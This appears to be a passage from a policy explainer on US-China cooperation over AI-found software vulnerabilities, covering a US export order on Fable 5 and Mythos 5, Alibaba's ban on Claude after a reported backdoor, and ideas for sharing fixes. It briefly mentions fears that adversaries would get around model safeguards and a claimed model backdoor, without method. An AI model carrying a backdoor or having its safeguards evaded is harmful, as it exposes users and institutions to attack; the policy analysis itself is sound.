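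On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US issued an export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public temporarily, and as of July, Washington still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. According to Asia Society, the government feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would get around Fable 5's safeguards. The order therefore treated the Chinese state and terrorists as parts of one problem, less than a month after Bessent had proposed working with China against non-state actors.

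China has also imposed restrictions. Tsinghua CISS reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. The center fears that such measures could escalate and undermine the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to American models could help Chinese defenders, but they would keep such access off the agenda. They quote Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

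The two countries could share software fixes without sharing the model. Chinese and American organisations use much of the same open-source software, so a fix found with Mythos can protect both. Chinese defenders already benefit whenever Glasswing's members publish such fixes. The two countries could also agree to send urgent fixes to each other's banks and hospitals before publication. This would protect those institutions sooner, but it would also show each government's hackers which flaws were still open elsewhere. It would be safer to release each fix everywhere at once and use the incident channel to flag the urgent ones.
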